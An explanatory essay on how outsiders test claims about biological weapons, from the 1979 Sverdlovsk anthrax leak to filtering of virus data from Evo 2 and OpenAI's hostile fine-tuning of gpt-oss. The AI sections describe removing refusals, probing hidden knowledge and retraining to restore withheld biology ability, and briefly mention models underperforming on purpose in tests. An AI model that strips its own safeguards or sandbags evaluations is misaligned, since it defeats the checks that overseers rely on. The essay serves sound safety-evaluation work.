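Nobody disputed that people had died of anthrax in April and May 1979 in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow, but the American and Soviet governments disagreed about how they had caught it. When the American embassy asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet government replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals. American intelligence agencies, relying mostly on secret evidence, believed that spores had escaped from a military biological facility in the city. According to Wade (1994), in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*, they estimated the release at about 10 kilograms, an amount that would have pointed to weapons production.

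In 1980 Meselson had advised the American government's working group on the outbreak, and he later pressed the Soviets for scientific discussions. In April 1988 three Soviet medical officials came to the United States and presented their account to more than 200 specialists. They reported 96 cases (79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin) and 64 deaths. They blamed a 29-ton batch of bone meal, used as animal feed, from a plant that had kept no record of sterilisation times. They said a ceramics factory had a cluster of cases because it had sold meat from an infected carcass. They also showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines.

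Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called this account plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks, and said the American version needed an objective review. The Federation of American Scientists, which published the article, told readers that the evidence for both the yellow rain and Sverdlovsk charges was largely discredited.

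The specialists had reviewed only what the Soviet government chose to show them, and none of them had investigated in the city. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records. Meselson noted that inhaled and intestinal anthrax are difficult or impossible to tell apart by symptoms alone. The autopsies were therefore very important, but the visitors had shown only a selection of pictures. Meselson asked for further study, including interviews with survivors. But the story's detail and coherence had made it more convincing than it should have been.

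### The victims and the wind

From 1990, Russian newspapers and magazines published interviews with Sverdlovsk doctors who questioned the official account blaming contaminated meat. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and the chairman of his own committee on biological and chemical disarmament then expressed doubt. Twelve years after the American accusation, outsiders still had only conflicting statements from officials.

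Meselson's team finally reached the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how they made up for the loss of the hospital records. They obtained a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, copied names and dates from gravestones, and read pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They also interviewed survivors and victims' relatives to find out where each patient had been before falling ill.

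The team knew where 66 patients lived and worked, and it mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Fifty-seven of these locations were in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running south from the military microbiology facility to the edge of the city. Three other patients worked outside the strip but lived in it.

The team dated the release to Monday 2 April. Five men who normally lived and worked outside the area had attended army reserve classes at a base inside the strip, starting that day, and the first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Weather records from the city's airport showed that between those dates the wind had blown along the strip only on 2 April, from 4 in the morning until 7 in the evening. During the rest of the month it blew from that direction in fewer than 2% of the readings. The team then extended the line of the strip into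 the countryside and found that it ran through six villages where livestock had died of anthrax, the farthest 50 kilometres away. Tainted meat would not explain why the cases lay along the path of the wind.

New cases continued to appear for about six weeks. Repeated meals of bad meat could explain this, but so could a single cloud if the spores survived in people's lungs. Meselson and colleagues cite experiments in which spores stayed alive for many weeks in the lungs of monkeys and other primates. The chairman of Yeltsin's committee had argued that a leak would have caused far more cases close to the facility than farther away. The team answered that a cloud widens as it thins. In its model, the dose along the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 kilometres from the source, but the total dose across the cloud's width fell by a factor of only 4. The team could not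 explain why nobody under 24 had caught inhalation anthrax.

Other laboratories could test the victims' preserved tissue. *PCR Analysis of Tissue Samples from the 1979 Sverdlovsk Anthrax Victims* (Jackson, Hugh-Jones and colleagues, 1998) reported multiple strains of the bacterium, although the Soviet physicians had reported a single strain from elementary tests. A later team sequenced the bacterium's genome from autopsy specimens, according to Infection Control Today's *TGen-NAU Study Generates Soviet Anthrax Pathogen Genome Autopsy Specimens*.

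The study appeared in *Science* in November 1994, more than fourteen years after the American charge. It confirmed where the anthrax had come from but not how much had escaped or what the facility had been doing with it. The team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram escaped, depending mainly on how susceptible people are to small doses. Even the upper figure is about ten thousand times smaller than the American estimate. Wade observed that a large research experiment, which the 1972 treaty allows, might have released so little, but asked why the Soviets would have lied so elaborately about a research accident. Evidence of what the military had intended had to come from inside the Soviet system. Defectors had described an illegal biological weapons program, and internal documents published in Hoffman (2010) show that Soviet leaders had debated how to cover it up.

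### The soil from al-Shifa

On 20 August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, in retaliation for the bombing of two American embassies in East Africa. The Clinton administration said the factory had made the nerve agent VX for Osama bin Laden's organisation. Its main public evidence was a single soil sample, secretly collected near the factory, that tested positive for EMPTA, a chemical used in making VX. Tucker found the same faults in this case as in the early work on yellow rain. No laboratory in a neutral country had confirmed the result, no control samples ruled out a contaminant such as pesticide residue, and no one had verified who handled the soil on its way to the laboratory. Outsiders did not get any of the soil to test, and the missiles had wrecked the building that inspectors might have searched.

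## Evo 2 and the claim that leaving out virus data made it safer

Outsiders never got any of the soil from al-Shifa, but anyone can download Evo 2, an AI model for DNA, and test its makers' claims about it. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released it in February 2025 with the chip company NVIDIA and scientists from three Californian universities. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), they trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, from more than 128,000 genomes. Evo 2 predicts the next letter in a stretch of DNA, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Biologists can use these predictions to judge whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, or to generate new DNA. The worry is that Evo 2 could help a skilled person design a more dangerous virus, though it cannot give instructions for laboratory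 procedures.

### What the makers claimed

The developers therefore left out the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as humans, other animals and plants), but kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they wanted to share the model openly without spreading the ability to manipulate and design human viruses. Outside experts had raised the possibility of misuse after the release of an earlier version, and the team worked with them on the exclusion.

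Brixi and colleagues gave three pieces of evidence that the model was weak on the missing viruses. The first was its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a sequence:

perplexity = exp( −(1/L) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here L is the length of the sequence and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the letter at position i. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, while a model that gives each of the four letters a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Evo 2's perplexity was high on viruses that infect eukaryotes. Its scores for mutated proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins worked in laboratory measurements. When the team tried to make it write proteins from human viruses, the results were effectively random.

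In its announcement, the Arc Institute said the scientists had excluded pathogens that infect humans and had "ensured that the model would not return productive answers" about them. Brixi and colleagues were more careful. They said they had excluded viruses, not all pathogens, and warned that someone might get around the exclusion by training the model further for a specific task.

### Training the model further

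Wei, Che and colleagues tested that possibility in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (October 2025). The team came from the data company Scale AI, two universities, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. They downloaded the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion parameters (the largest has 40 billion) and built a set of tests called BioRiskEval. The tests measure how well a model predicts the sequences of viruses that infect humans, the effects of mutations in those viruses, and virulence, meaning how deadly a strain is.

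To test the model on mutations, Wei and colleagues compared its ranking of about 156,000 mutants with the ranking from laboratory experiments. They used a rank correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical, and averaged its absolute value over 16 sets of experiments. The released model scored 0.034, which agrees with its makers' own finding that it could barely predict the effects of these mutations. After further training on viral sequences, it scored 0.164. The extra training took only about 29 hours on one high-end chip.

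The gain is large relative to the starting point, but the final score is still low. A rank correlation of 0.164 means that one ranking accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the other (0.164 squared). Wei and colleagues also compared Evo 2 with ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out such viruses, and found that the retrained Evo 2 performed nearly as well. But ESM 2 is itself relatively poor at predicting mutations in viral proteins, so this result is weaker than it sounds. ESM 2 also differs from Evo 2 in design and training data, so its performance cannot be used to estimate how Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering.

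Further training helped less when the training viruses were more distantly related to the one being tested. Wei and colleagues held back one virus species and trained the model on its close relatives in the same genus. The model soon predicted the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. When they held back a whole genus and trained on more distant relatives, the perplexity fell by about 20% in one case and did not fall significantly in the other. A developer would therefore gain little by leaving out a single dangerous species while keeping its close relatives, but leaving out a broad group gives more protection.

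### A signal in the released model

Wei and colleagues also found that the released model contained more information about viruses than its predictions showed. As a model processes a sequence, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers. The team fitted a simple statistical formula, called a linear probe, to predict the effects of mutations from these numbers. Without any further training of Evo 2, the correlation was 0.159, almost as high as retraining had achieved. For virulence it was 0.46, on a different measure of correlation. This is an elicitation gap, because the makers had judged the model's knowledge of mutations by its ordinary output and seen none.

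Some of this signal came from the probe, which learns from laboratory measurements. Wei and colleagues checked for this by fitting the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1, a text model not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2 scored 53% higher than Llama 3.1 for mutations and 77% higher for virulence, which implies that Llama 3.1 scored roughly 0.10 and 0.26. Evo 2 had therefore learnt something relevant to viruses from the DNA left in its training data, but much of each score did not depend on that knowledge. The virulence test also used only one type of virus, so its result may not hold for others.

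A month later, a second team retrained the model and reported the results in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025). They tested whether it could identify mutations that help a virus escape antibodies, using a virus that was in neither the original training data nor their own. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The released model did no better than guessing, the retrained model scored 0.59, and an existing tool built for the task scored 0.8.

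| Test | Released model | After further training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation effects, from ordinary output (Wei and colleagues) | 0.034 | 0.164 | ESM 2: similar to the retrained model |
| Mutation effects, from a probe (Wei and colleagues) | 0.159 | almost unchanged | text model: roughly 0.10 |
| Virulence, from a probe (Wei and colleagues) | 0.46 | about 5% higher | text model: roughly 0.26 |
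| Escape from antibodies (Black and colleagues) | about 0.5 (chance) | 0.59 | specialised tool: 0.8 |

As a control, Black and colleagues also retrained a second copy of the model on viruses that infect only bacteria. On human viruses absent from both copies' training data, the median perplexity was 3.83 for the released model, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the copy trained on human viruses. The difference between the two retrained copies was not statistically significant, and all three figures are close to 4, the score for blind guessing. The copy trained on human viruses reached 2.16 on the viruses in its training data, so most of what it had learnt was specific to those genomes. The team had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model could handle at once, which may have worsened its performance.

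### Models with and without the filter

Neither team could tell how much the filtering had achieved, because nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own models. They used the ESM 2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with filtered and unfiltered versions that were otherwise the same. Any difference between the versions should come mainly from the filter, although the team had the resources for only one training run of each.

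The filter worked. In the largest models, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation on viral mutations by 0.124 and left the results for other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without the filter and by only 0.071 with it. But one virus family accounted for most of the loss, and for some others the filter barely changed predictions about mutations.

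Further training on the missing proteins then undid nearly all of this. Recovery took more computing for larger models, but even for the largest it cost less than $80. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data. Several of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose summary of the study, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), describes filtering in slightly softer terms as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The institute adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights.

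All three studies found that further training restores at least part of what filtering removes. Maiwald and colleagues also found that models generalise poorly to virus families missing from their training, and Wei and colleagues saw a similar weakness when they held back one genus and trained on others from the same family. The main disagreement is over how much filtering achieves. Wei and colleagues suggest that current filtering may not be particularly effective, partly because their probes found a signal in the released model. Maiwald and colleagues also used probes, to predict which parts of a protein touch, and found that the larger filtered models did worse on viral proteins than their unfiltered counterparts. These results are compatible, since a filter can remove much of a model's knowledge of viruses and still leave some behind. Comparing filtered and unfiltered models is the better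 guide to what the filter removed, but Maiwald and colleagues compared protein models, and their result may not hold for a much larger DNA model.

Developers also filter the data used to train ordinary text models, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and in such models filtering has looked harder to undo. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that filtered text models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens, or pieces of text. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that this much training would cost less than $100. An attacker would also need suitable data and some skill in machine learning. Much of the data on viral sequences is public, and *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, argues that chatbots can now help with the machine learning. GovAI concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse but does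 not block it.

### How much of the claim survived

The narrow version of the makers' claim held up. Evo 2 as released, judged by its ordinary output, is very weak on human viruses, and both teams that retrained it confirmed this before changing anything. They also confirmed the makers' warning about further training. The probes worked without changing the model, which is a qualification the makers had not given. The Arc Institute's public assurance holds up least well because it mentioned neither problem.

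None of this shows that a retrained Evo 2 could help anyone make a virus. Wei and colleagues say its abilities remain limited and are not easy to exploit for harm. Maiwald and colleagues say their tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and that no benchmark yet connects the two for such models. For the task Black and colleagues tested, a better tool already existed, so a malicious user would have had little reason to retrain Evo 2 for it.

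Low average scores are not fully reassuring either. Black and colleagues point out that a malicious user can tolerate far more failures than a drug developer, so a model that is usually wrong but occasionally produces something new and workable might be more worrying than one with better average predictions. Neither they nor Wei and colleagues tested whether retraining improves the model's ability to write viral sequences, which is closer to design than the predictions they measured. They also did not retrain the 40-billion-parameter version.

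### What the checkers had

Of the five things a checker needs, the model was the easiest to get. Brixi and colleagues released the weights, the code and the whole training dataset under an open licence. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose Evo 2 for an unrelated security study, *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, partly because they could check their results against the training data. Outsiders can also search the dataset to see whether the viruses are missing. With a closed dataset they would have to take the developer's word, and *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that such datasets create uncertainty about a model's abilities that outsiders cannot easily resolve.

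The tests were available too, because the laboratory measurements of mutations were already public. The published procedure was good enough for two teams to retrain the model within nine months of its release. They lacked an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. They didn't need permission to train one, but the original training used more than 2,000 high-end chips for several months, which is far beyond most university budgets.

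Brixi and colleagues never said how weak the model had to be, or how much computing power an attacker should need to restore its abilities, for the exclusion to count as a success. Without an agreed rule for interpreting the results, a reader can treat the rise from 0.034 to 0.164 as a failed safeguard or as a small change in a poor predictor. Black and colleagues call for tests designed to rule out particular harms with enough confidence, but leave their design to future research.

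The three teams that checked the claim needed no approval from the Arc Institute to publish. Two of Black's co-authors had worked on Evo 2, so that study was not fully independent, but they still reported a weakness in their own project's safeguard. Wei and colleagues made their code public, arguing that the data and software they had used were already available. Black and colleagues removed some details of their method and share their code only on reasonable request. Maiwald and colleagues described their methods at length but withheld the model weights, the filtered data and the code for further training because they considered their main finding a possible information hazard. Anyone checking their result would have to train the models again from scratch, so it is harder to check than the original claim about Evo 2.

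## gpt-oss and the claim that hostile fine-tuning would not make it dangerous

After the Arc Institute released Evo 2, outsiders retrained it and recovered part of what its makers had tried to leave out. OpenAI ran that kind of test itself on gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight text models, before releasing them on 5 August 2025. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single high-end chip. Unlike Evo 2, it can discuss a laboratory procedure in ordinary language. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company could not add safeguards or revoke access once people had downloaded the models.

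OpenAI claimed that gpt-oss-120b would stay below the "High" threshold for biological capability even if a skilled and well-funded attacker fine-tuned it (trained it further) to cause harm. Under OpenAI's own policy, a model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats, beyond what they could manage without it. OpenAI also claimed that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models in general.

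### Playing the attacker

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the danger by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that a determined attacker would alter the model first. They therefore altered gpt-oss-120b as such an attacker might. They first trained it to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it worse at general science questions. They then tried to make it as good at biology as they could by training it to do biology tasks and search the web.

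Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who has technical skill, a strong training system, the means to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who cannot build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is not a novice, but the High threshold concerns help for novices. They note that assembling some of their training data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. If they overestimated the attacker, their results should overstate the danger, which is safer than understating it.

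This design fits the exception that Barnett and Thiergart allow for testers who can get more out of a model than likely attackers could. But OpenAI estimated what attackers could do in 2025, and people can keep retraining the same weights for years. GovAI reports that a non-expert with an AI coding agent later retrained Evo 2 in a weekend, so an attacker may soon need much less skill than OpenAI assumed.

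OpenAI also left out people who might make the model more dangerous without meaning to. METR, which reviewed the study's method, gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights, which an attacker could use as a starting point.

### Four tests of biology

OpenAI measured the results with four tests of its own:

- Tacit Knowledge is a multiple-choice test of things that specialists know but seldom write down.
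- Gryphon Free Response asks for long answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release. OpenAI wrote the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens, and another AI model grades the answers.
- ProtocolQA describes a published laboratory procedure with a mistake in it and the bad result that followed, and asks how to fix it. OpenAI used its harder, open-ended version.
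- TroubleshootingBench does much the same with procedures that scientists wrote up from their own laboratory work and that are not online.

The scores below are percentages from Wallace and colleagues. The expert scores come from the paper and from OpenAI's model card. Each version of gpt-oss includes the changes in the columns to its left. o3 is OpenAI's closed-weight model, shown here in a helpful-only version.

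| Test | gpt-oss as released | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology training added | Best other open model | o3 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 63 or 80 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3) | 72.0 | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1) | 39.2 | 42 or 54 |
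| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The fully trained gpt-oss was practically level with o3 on the first two tests. Wallace and colleagues write that it beat o3 by a point on Tacit Knowledge, while the scores in their own chart put it 1.2 points behind, but a difference that small means little either way. The gaps on the two troubleshooting tests are larger, at 11 and 6.5 points. Even these are less solid than they look, because the tests are short. If a model answers n questions and gets a share s of them right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

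1.96 × √( s(1 − s) / n ).

For a score of 28.2% on ProtocolQA's 108 questions, that is about 8.5 points in either direction. The 11-point gap could therefore be partly due to luck in which questions were chosen, although o3 also scored higher on the other troubleshooting test.

On Tacit Knowledge, whether the altered model outperformed human experts depends on the baseline. It beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile, who did better than about four-fifths of the others, but fell short of the 80% that experts reached collectively when OpenAI counted their most popular answer to each question. On ProtocolQA it scored far below both the median expert (42%) and the collective answer (54%), and on TroubleshootingBench it scored about 11 points below the 80th-percentile expert. These last two results are OpenAI's best evidence that the model stayed below High, because it scored below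 every published expert baseline on both tests.

SecureBio, an outside organization, then ran four tests. They covered knowledge of particular human pathogens, basic methods of molecular biology, troubleshooting virology experiments, and niche knowledge that only a few specialists hold. Wallace and colleagues report that the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI says in the model card that gpt-oss remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". Both may be right, since the model card also covers SecureBio's longer design tasks and questioning by its experts. The model card's account is more reassuring, but it gives no scores to support that conclusion.

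The evidence is stronger for OpenAI's claim about other open-weight models. In its own tests, OpenAI gave the altered gpt-oss browsing and special training but gave the three other models neither, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could do with those models. Even so, Kimi K2 scored within about a point of the altered gpt-oss on Tacit Knowledge, and Qwen3 outscored it on Gryphon Free Response. The altered gpt-oss was clearly ahead of all three only on TroubleshootingBench.

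That conclusion depended partly on timing, however. When SecureBio, the outside tester, did its work, DeepSeek R1 was the strongest open-weight model available for comparison, and the altered gpt-oss generally did somewhat better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 came out partway through the study, and OpenAI tested them itself and found that they had caught up. The finding that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the field therefore rests on OpenAI's own follow-up tests.

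### The elicitation gap

The released model scored 0.0 on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. With the refusals removed, it scored 62.5, about three times the expert baseline. Anyone who had relied on the first score would have mistaken refusal for inability. This is the widest kind of elicitation gap and the easiest to close, because people have long known several ways to remove refusals from open-weight models. On the other three tests, whose questions look harmless, removing refusals made little difference.

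Browsing had more effect there, adding 8.4 points on Tacit Knowledge and about 4 points on average across the four tests. The biology training that followed added only about 2 points on average, and 0.3 on Tacit Knowledge. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to browsing, so an attacker could apparently get most of it without the expensive biology training.

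Biology training may have added little because gpt-oss was already near its limit, since OpenAI had trained it heavily on reasoning before release. The biology training could also have been better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were fairly small and incomplete, that their supporting software was simple, and that they may have fallen short of the model's full ability. Their result is the best that one capable team managed before a release, which may not be the worst case named in the paper's title.

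Wallace and colleagues did not try training gpt-oss on the biology that OpenAI had withheld from it. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the original training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether the cut mattered, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology datasets had not been halved. When neither model refused to answer, the two did about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues infer that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology. But the comparison covers only the halving of the datasets, not the removal of hazardous documents, and the team acknowledges that restoring those documents might help more than its own training did.

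A tester can also spend more computing on each answer. Wallace and colleagues ran the model at its highest reasoning setting and tried majority voting, in which the model answers a question several times independently and the most popular answer wins. Scores did not improve. A small example shows why they might not. Suppose that a question has two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. With three votes, the chance of a correct majority is

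0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

Voting has raised the model's chances by almost 5 points. But on a question where the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.352, a drop of the same size. Voting corrects errors the model makes occasionally, but makes a wrong answer more likely on questions it usually gets wrong. If a test contains similar numbers of both kinds of question, the total score barely changes.

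The result therefore rules out only one simple way of using more computing power. An attacker could also combine several models, use specialised software, or make many attempts and pick out the good ones. In the cybersecurity half of the study, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. Repeated attempts help more in hacking than in biology, because a hacker quickly sees which one worked. A model may also underperform on purpose during a test, in which case its score would understate its ability.

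### How far below High was o3?

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below High. The altered model was no better than o3 overall, so OpenAI reasoned that it should be below High too. This reasoning depends on the earlier judgement, which outsiders also could not check.

That judgement may have been a close one. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold and notes that it had exceeded the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was then using. The exception was ProtocolQA, so the judgement depended heavily on a single test of 108 questions. One outside reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covered real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it gave a safety signal that no other test supplied.

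Ho and Berg, who reviewed the biology tests AI companies used in 2025, consider SecureBio's virology test much more informative about real danger than the collection ProtocolQA comes from, partly because it targets practical knowledge relevant to making animal pathogens. OpenAI found that every model it tried scored above the average expert on a version of that virology test. The models did badly on ProtocolQA, but one could object that Ho and Berg trust that test less. They were judging the easier multiple-choice originals, though, which weakens the objection. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added during the study, weakens it further, because o3 and gpt-oss also fell short of its expert baseline.

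Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was less sure than OpenAI that either gpt-oss or o3 fell below High. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, he personally estimated a chance of about 25% that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High, and 35% for o3. If o3 has a one-in-three chance of having been High, showing that another model is slightly weaker is much weaker evidence that the other model is below High. Greenblatt thought OpenAI had presented its results fairly and had made a reasonable, though not intensive, effort to bring out the model's ability. He agreed that gpt-oss was not much better than other open-weight models, but did not accept that the tests ruled out High.

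A reader who replied to Greenblatt thought the danger was close to zero, arguing that the developers had tuned gpt-oss so closely to benchmarks that its scores exaggerated its ability, and that it did worse on unfamiliar or private tests. Greenblatt found this plausible. Another reader, who had laboratory experience, doubted that any written test could settle the matter, because much of the skill is manual. Brent and McKelvey (2025), however, argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments that treat unwritten know-how as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who managed complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. If they are right, a model that debugs protocols worse than an expert could still help a determined amateur.

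Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had faced similar doubts about ChatGPT Agent, a closed model that could carry out tasks on the web, but had treated that model as High. NTI's *Risky Business* praises the decision as precautionary because OpenAI had no definitive evidence of the risk. Precaution is easier with a closed model, since the company can classify it as High, add safeguards to its service and still sell it. It does not have that option after releasing a model's weights, so a High rating for gpt-oss would have called the release into question. OpenAI may have had good evidence that the two models differed in ability, but outsiders could not tell whether it had required equally strong evidence in both cases.

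The comparison with other open-weight models avoids this problem, because it doesn't require anyone to know where the threshold is. But each developer can compare its model with the last release and find only a small increase in risk, while the increases add up. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. They also expect that even small open-weight models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. Even a small increase could cause serious harm. Greenblatt guessed that the release might cause about 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, which is an average over many possible outcomes, most of them with no attack. He still tentatively supported the release, partly because open weights help safety researchers. In the 2026 conference version of the study, the OpenAI team concluded that the "net new harm"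 from releasing gpt-oss was limited.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, to examine the method before the release. METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and records from a trial run on o4-mini. The reviewers also questioned the researchers in a session that OpenAI says lasted an hour. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

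METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because so much depended on it. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran every model. OpenAI also added training material that resembled ProtocolQA more closely, in case the models had scored low only because they had not trained on similar material. In response to the reviewers as a group, it built a new troubleshooting test from material that models could not have seen in training. A reader of the finished paper could not have prompted any of these changes, and some of them bear directly on the result.

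METR reads the model card as showing that OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's own table credits OpenAI with eight, including five of the six urgent ones. This difference matters little. OpenAI says that it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all three reviewers, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had called urgent. METR counts five of its seven requests about elicitation as done, but only two of its six requests for additional tests.

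METR's urgent request for clear criteria for High was the one that OpenAI only partly met. METR wanted to know, for example, which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, likely threats, available safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning that it had fixed them before seeing the results. As of October 2025, OpenAI had not told METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them, or how it had registered them.

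Without the criteria, a reader can't tell how close gpt-oss came, even with the published baselines. OpenAI gives two baselines for Tacit Knowledge, and the altered model scores between them. For ProtocolQA, Wallace and colleagues describe 54% as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while OpenAI's model card calls it the experts' consensus. o3 missed the threshold by less than 3 points if it was the median expert's 42%, and by almost 15 if it was 54%.

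Publishing thresholds has some drawbacks. Tests go out of date, and METR concedes that fixed public thresholds are awkward when a developer adds new tests. Applying thresholds mechanically could also force a bad decision when the tests are flawed, as the early version of ProtocolQA was. METR suggests a compromise in which the developer updates its thresholds regularly but shows them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests. This seems unlikely to create an information hazard, because an attacker would learn nothing about biology from the required score on a troubleshooting test.

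METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval. METR says its conclusions did not change, but OpenAI did ask for one substantive cut. METR's discussion of the request for clear criteria had compared the published paper with the earlier draft, and OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. Readers therefore know that METR made a comparison on the point where the two disagreed, but not what it showed. METR disclosed the cut in a footnote. In 2003 the public learnt less than this about the engineers' report on the Iraqi trailers.

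The reviewers saw far less of OpenAI's evidence than the WMD Commission saw of the intelligence on Iraq. But METR gave its advice while OpenAI could still change the tests, whereas the commission reported two years after the invasion.

### What outsiders could repeat

Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b, remove its refusals and ask it new questions about biology. Wallace and colleagues note that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many earlier open-weight models, so a small team could manage this part of the experiment. *ProtocolQA* also has a public multiple-choice version that an outsider could rewrite as open-ended questions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this freedom to test as an advantage of open weights, but notes that there is little research on safety tools designed for such models.

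Outsiders cannot repeat most of the rest of the experiment. OpenAI did not release the altered weights, its internal biology data or the training system it uses for its own reasoning models, and few outside groups could spend a seven-figure sum on computing. They also cannot obtain the helpful-only version of o3 used for comparison. The Tacit Knowledge questions were unpublished when the model card came out, and SecureBio keeps its virology questions private. The released model also differs slightly from the one tested, because the paper's scores come from a version made shortly before the final one.

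OpenAI had good reason to withhold the altered weights, since attackers could have used them directly. Wallace and colleagues described their method only in general terms for the same reason. SecureBio's tests partly make up for this, because they used SecureBio's own questions on the altered model. But outsiders now have to rely on the paper and METR's review to judge whether OpenAI trained that model well.

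No known published study repeats the biology experiment on gpt-oss. The nearest work uses other models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from two older families of open-weight models, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, and measured how much dangerous ability in biology, chemistry and hacking this uncovered. It uncovered more in larger models. That supports OpenAI's decision to test a version without refusals, but it does not show how much dangerous ability gpt-oss could gain from additional biology training. Wei and colleagues studied additional training, but only on Evo 2.

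The lack of a contrary result is only weak support for OpenAI's claim. Few groups have the money to try, and one that succeeded might keep quiet to avoid showing others how. Interest has probably also moved to newer systems. SecureBio reports that leading models have since passed its human-expert baselines, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model a score of 68% on SecureBio's test of niche biological knowledge.

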